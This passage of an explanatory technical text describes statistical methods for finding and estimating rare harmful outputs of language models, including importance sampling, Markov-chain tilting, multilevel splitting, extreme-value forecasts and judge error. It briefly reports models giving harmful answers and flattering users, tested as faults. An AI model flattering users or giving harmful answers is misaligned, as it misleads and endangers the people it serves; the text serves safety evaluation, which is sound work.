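The random sample is meant to catch harm with w near 1. *Clio* (2024) describes a similar check that Anthropic used on its safety classifiers. A model rated a random sample of conversations with Claude from 1 to 5 for concerning behaviour, and Anthropic compared the ratings with the classifiers' scores for each cluster of conversations. Clusters with high ratings but low classifier scores pointed to harm that the classifiers might be missing.

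Suppose the health model has written 100,000 answers, and people can review 1,000 of them. A threshold of w < 0.1 selects 12,000 answers. Of these, 10,000 open by thanking the user, 100 recommend a dangerous dose, and 1,900 are unusual but harmless. Clustering produces 20 groups, one of which has 125 answers and includes all 100 that recommend a dangerous dose. The reviewers read 30 answers from each group and 400 random ones.

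The 30 answers from that group will include about 24 dangerous doses. Without the grouping, 600 answers drawn from the low-weight set would include about five, because most would be thank-yous. 600 answers drawn from all the outputs would include fewer than one on average. The next table compares this plan with two simpler ones.

| Reviews of groups / random reviews | Dangerous doses expected | Antibiotics for a cold expected | Chance of seeing the antibiotics advice |
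|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 600 / 400 | 24 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A purely random review has a 37% chance of missing the dangerous doses, and a review of only the low weights always misses the antibiotics. The mixed plan will probably find both. After seeing two answers that recommend antibiotics for a cold, reviewers can write a rule to search all 100,000 answers for the rest.

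The result depends on the grouping. If the clustering put the dangerous doses in the same group as the thank-yous, reviewing 30 outputs from that group would have only about a 26% chance of catching a dangerous dose. Large groups are therefore worth splitting further or reviewing more heavily.

An automatic judge could check all 100,000 answers, which would make the ranking unnecessary for any harm it detects. The groups would still be useful for finding harm that the judge's instructions don't cover, because a person who reads 30 similar answers may notice a problem they share.

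The pool must also be large enough to contain the harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. In the health example, a harmful kind of answer might have w near 1 and make up 0.01% of the output. It would then occur about ten times among the 100,000 answers, but the 400 random reviews would have only a 4% chance of including one.

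## Estimating how often a rare harmful output occurs

Once reviewers have found a harmful kind of answer, they will want to know how often the model gives it. If it comes up once in a million replies, a test of a few thousand will almost certainly miss it, yet a model that sends a million replies a day will give it about once a day. Counting harmful answers in a random sample works only down to a certain rate, below which reviewers need other methods.

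### What plain sampling can show

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, then n independent answers contain no harmful one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, the 95% upper limit used earlier for regions with no samples. If none of 10,000 answers is harmful, the limit is 0.03%, and a model just below it would still give almost 300 harmful answers in a million.

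If a sample of 10,000 answers contains 10 harmful ones, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful answers found, so it is 32% with 10 harmful answers and 10% with 100. Finding 100 harmful answers takes about a million samples if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 million if it is 1 in a million.

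### Rare answers and rare prompts

Let Q(c) be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt c is harmful. The overall rate is the average of Q(c) over the prompts that users send. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every prompt has Q(c) = 0.0001, or that one prompt in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 on average, and a tester samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. If every prompt carries the same risk, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answer. If all the risk comes from one prompt in 10,000, that chance rises to 99%, because the 100 prompts rarely include a bad one. The 10,000 answers then give little more information than 100 answers to different prompts would. Using a new prompt for each answer makes the chance 37% in both cases, so it is the better way to estimate the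 overall rate.

The same overall rate of harmful outputs can come from one bad kind of prompt or from a small risk on every prompt. A developer can block the bad kind of prompt, but a small risk on every prompt needs a different fix. Most of the methods below address either rare answers to a given prompt or rare prompts among many.

### Importance sampling for a single prompt

For one prompt, the harmful answers can come from a proposal model, a substitute that gives them more often. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate we want is the target model's total probability of harmful answers:

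Q(c) = Σ p_target(x|c) · h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by the proposal's probability leaves the sum unchanged:

Q(c) = Σ q_proposal(x|c) · [p_target(x|c) / q_proposal(x|c)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's answers. To estimate it, one draws k answers from the proposal, adds up the ratios p_target/q_proposal for the harmful ones, and divides by k. As before, the two models' token probabilities give each ratio exactly.

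Suppose the target gives a harmful answer of kind A once in 10,000 times, and the proposal gives it once in 10. Each such answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 100 are of kind A, and their weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative standard error is about 9.5%. Plain sampling from the target would need 1.1 million answers to be as precise.

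Now suppose the target also gives a second kind of harmful answer, B, which the proposal almost never gives.

| Kind | Target's rate | Proposal's rate | Weight | Expected in 1,000 proposal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 | 100 |
| B | 0.04% | 0.0001% | 400 | 0.001 |

The true rate is 0.05%. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the sample contains no answer of kind B, and the estimate is about 0.01%, a fifth of the true rate. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because it reflects only the answers in the sample. In the remaining run, a single answer of kind B adds 400/1,000 and raises the estimate to about 40%. The average over all runs equals the true rate, but someone who does only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low. If the proposal can't produce B at all, a case of the support mismatch discussed earlier, even the average is too low.

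Drawing half of the answers from the target itself, and computing the weights for this mixture, limits every weight to at most 2. This prevents the absurd estimate of 40%, but 1,000 answers from the mixture still contain no answer of kind B about 82% of the time.

A plain sample from the target is a better check. If the estimate of 0.01% were right, 10,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. They actually contain five on average. Reading the harmful answers would also show that most are of a kind absent from the proposal's output.

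Weights also vary among answers of the same kind, because the two models differ in their wording. If the log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then k harmful answers are equivalent to only about k·e^(−s²) equally weighted ones. A hundred harmful answers are equivalent to about 37 when s = 1, and to fewer than two when s = 2. A good proposal therefore gives harmful answers much more often than the target but otherwise writes almost exactly like it. The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal Q(c), so a single sample would be enough, but building this proposal would require knowing all the harmful answers and their probabilities in advance.

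### A test on five language models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same 313 harmful requests. The earlier comparison of most-likely and sampled answers covered only Llama-3.1-8B, and the table extends it to all five models they tested. A small language model trained for the task judged whether answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
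|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. Phi-4 looks almost as risky as either in the first column but far less risky than both in the second.

For each model, the proposal was an altered version that errs more often. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal, and their estimates mostly agreed with plain counts over 10,000 answers from the target. Overall, importance sampling matched the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

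They also tested two models on harmless prompts that could lead them to flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 prompts for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison on harmful requests left out every request for which the plain count was zero, which was 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The smallest estimates, which go down to five in a trillion, are therefore unchecked. Including those requests could not have confirmed them, because a count of zero in 10,000 is compatible with any rate up to 0.03%.

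Leaving out requests with no hits also distorts the comparison near the limit. A request with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 61% chance of producing no hits and being left out. If it stays in, the rate from plain counting is at least 1 in 10,000, which is twice the true rate, so a correct estimate would look too low.

### From one request to many

How often a request produces harmful output can depend heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful output. The estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

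They did check this result by plain sampling, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests. In their original wording, 11% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% in the wording with the highest estimated rate. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users phrase the same question differently.

A collection of estimates is more useful. Let F(τ) be the share of test requests with a rate of at most τ. If new requests come from the same source, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a rate above τ is

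1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the test requests exceed τ, at least one of 100 new requests will exceed it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 rewordings, computed F from a random 30%, and closely predicted the worst rates among the other 70%.

The random split made this test easier than it sounds. Such a split puts about seven or eight rewordings of each request in the smaller part and the rest in the larger, so the "unseen" requests were rewordings of the seen ones. Holding out all rewordings of some requests would have been a harder test. The formula also makes no predictions beyond the largest rate in the test set, because F equals 1 there.

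### A random walk through answers

Importance sampling requires a proposal that someone has to build. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare answers with the original model alone. Their method needs a graded score φ(x) for each answer, such as how hard it is to read. It then samples from a tilted distribution,

p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) · p_target(x),

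in which extreme scores are more common. With λ = −1, an answer scoring three points higher than another becomes e³, or about 20, times more common relative to it than under the original model.

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a random walk through answers in which each step depends only on the current answer. Each step cuts that answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours the desired scores. After enough steps, the answers follow the tilted distribution. Chains with different values of λ cover overlapping ranges of scores, and a statistical procedure combines their samples and reverses the tilting to recover the original probabilities.

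The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, to generate 100-token continuations of a fixed opening. One score measured the text's reading difficulty and the other its probability. For each score, the chains generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but could measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower.

Some of the rare texts with the highest difficulty scores repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability. A tester who estimated only how often rare texts occur would not have learned this.

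Estimates in the extreme tails were imprecise. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues think the tail estimates are probably correct only to an order of magnitude. They also used a standard diagnostic to discard chains that had not converged, but such diagnostics can't reveal a region that no chain has visited.

The method needs only completions from the model, not its parameters, though the provider must let the user continue a partly written answer. Harm is harder to target than readability. If the judge only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless", a chain that has found no harmful answers has no signal to guide its search. Dorman and colleagues recommend a score that changes smoothly and correlates with the property of interest. They have not tried the method on harmful outputs.

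### Rare prompts and rare internal states

Sometimes the model's output for each prompt is fixed, so an output is rare only because the prompts that produce it are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem. Wu and Hilton drew prompts at random, one token at a time, and asked how often models with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to obtain reference rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods under test could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to measure such low rates reliably.

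Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They sampled prompts from a distribution that favoured tokens likely to trigger the output, then reweighted the results. Another method, which did not search for triggering prompts, recorded the model's internal activations just before the final layer that scores the next token. It split each recorded vector into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

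Importance sampling did better than recombination, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue for methods that don't need to find a trigger. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely.

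Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test with multilevel splitting. This technique breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let s be a score that reaches zero when the event occurs, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 be intermediate levels. Then

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

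In Parulekar and Liu's version, s is the target token's score minus that of its strongest competitor, and the samples are internal activations rather than prompts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N activation vectors and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them exceeds, such as the top tenth, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Move each copy by small random steps, and reject any step that falls below the level.
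4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

With N = 1,000 and a share of one tenth, six levels reach a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the random steps make the copies independent, each level adds 0.009 to the squared relative error, for a total of 0.054 and a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million draws for the same precision. But if copies stay close to the survivors they came from, the error is larger, and the procedure can miss a second route to the event if that route looked unpromising at an early level.

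The random steps also require a model of which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu transformed the activations to remove correlations, then fitted a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails to each coordinate. The estimate strictly applies to this fitted distribution rather than to real prompts, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any prompt. They traced several severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

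### Scoring the estimates

Whether splitting improved on recombination depends on how one measures error. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero is useless but has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates, which are unknown outside a test.

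Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that remains finite at zero. For a true rate r and an estimate e, it is

r^(α−2) · ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = r to t = e.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how much more the rule penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. For fixed α and ε, the rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest estimate. The table gives the penalties when ε is negligible.

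| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

With α = 1.5, which weights overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting did better than every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. A team that must not overlook a catastrophic failure may prefer a method that overestimates, but accuracy will matter more to a team deciding which of many alarms to investigate first.

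The importance sampling methods, which had ranked first in 2024, often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The ranking most likely reversed because the earlier adjustment had replaced those zeros with small positive numbers. How heavily a zero counts now depends on the evaluator's choice of ε, but Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

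None of the methods is precise at these rates. Even the reference rates are noisy, since 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four hits at a rate of 10⁻⁹, which gives a relative error of 48%. The estimators' errors are much larger, with standard deviations across target tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of roughly 4 to 1,000. The tests also cover only tiny models, single tokens and prompts made of unrelated tokens, so they don't show that splitting can estimate the rate of harmful answers from a full-sized model in ordinary use.

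### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer about to release a model may have 1,000 test prompts and expect 100,000 real ones after release. Some of the real prompts will probably be riskier than any test prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how much riskier by extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts.

Jones and colleagues start from Q(c), the probability of a harmful answer to prompt c, which is informative even when no sampled answer was harmful. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log Q(c)). Extreme-value theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given ψ falls along a straight line as ψ increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

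If we write the worst rate as 10⁻ᵏ, then in practice k shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a rate of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a rate of at least 10⁻³. Then k has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The next two values of k are 2.25 and about 1.69, so we would expect a rate of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

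The combined risk from many prompts can matter more than the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, by drawing rates for the new prompts from the test results and the extended tail.

One test of the forecasts used prompts seeking information about 19 dangerous substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict how often the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts would produce a harmful output. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the misses must have been very large. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% came within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst rate in 34% of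 cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these tests, Q(c) was the probability of one particular harmful text, because a model can compute that in a single pass. But a real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the rates were much higher. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both suggest that importance sampling could estimate Q(c) for this method with less computation.

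In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt their prompts to the model and users find new applications. Using test prompts collected from a trial release makes the assumption more plausible, but only while people keep using the model in the same way.

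The forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose 1 in 10,000 prompts uses a trick that nearly always elicits the harmful output. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case a forecast based on its ten highest scores can't account for the trick. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten such prompts.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need and in the rates at which anyone has tested them.

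| Method | Access needed | Rarity reached in tests | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling of n answers | answers only | about 3/n | finds nothing |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | the model's parameters | about 10⁻⁴, where plain counts could check it | misses harm that the proposal rarely produces |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | continuations of partial answers, and a graded score | well below 1 in 4 million, for readability | never reaches some rare answers |
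| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | internal activations | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, in models of up to four layers | samples activations unlike those of real prompts |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | a harm rate for each test prompt | up to 1,000 times more prompts than in the test | overlooks kinds of prompts absent from the test |

Importance sampling has the best evidence for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers to known prompts, and a developer has the access it requires. An outside auditor who can only send prompts must rely mainly on plain sampling, perhaps with an extreme-value forecast based on repeated answers. A plain sample from the target model is useful alongside any method because it can expose an estimate that is far too low, though it can't confirm a rate of one in a million.

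### When the judge errs more often than the model

All the estimates of harm also depend on the judge. Suppose it wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless answers and misses a fraction m of the harmful ones. The rate it reports is then

Q·(1 − m) + (1 − Q)·f.

If 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, and a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, a million answers will produce about 10 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. The estimated rate is then about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times the true rate. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error caused by false flags.

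Importance sampling does not solve this problem, and a few false alarms can badly distort its estimate. In the example with kind A alone, each harmful answer had a weight of 0.001. Harmless answers make up 99.99% of the target's output and 90% of the proposal's, so their average weight is 1.11. One false alarm among 1,000 proposal answers therefore adds about 0.11 percentage points to the estimate, eleven times the true rate. Reviewers should read the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

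Comparing importance sampling with plain counts can't reveal the judge's errors if both methods use the same judge, as they did in the tests by Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that their judge is fallible. Their counts of requests with at least one harmful answer are especially sensitive to false alarms, because one false alarm among a request's 10,000 answers is enough to add that request to the count. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to draw a harmful answer from a safe model.

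The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is better than that. Only 17.9% of the requests produced any alarm for that model, so the false-alarm rate there is at most about 1 in 50,000. If the judge errs equally often on the other models' answers, false alarms could account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the error rate may differ between models, since each declines requests differently.

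People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers, about 1,010 in the example above. Finding the harmful answers that a judge misses is much harder. If the judge in that example missed half of the harmful answers, five would lie among 999,000 unflagged ones, and a review of 1,000 unflagged answers would have only a 0.5% chance of including one. Testing the judge on a set of known harmful answers gives a rough correction. If it misses 30 out of 100, people can remove the false alarms from the estimate and then divide it by 0.7. This assumes that the harmful answers in the model's output resemble those in the set.
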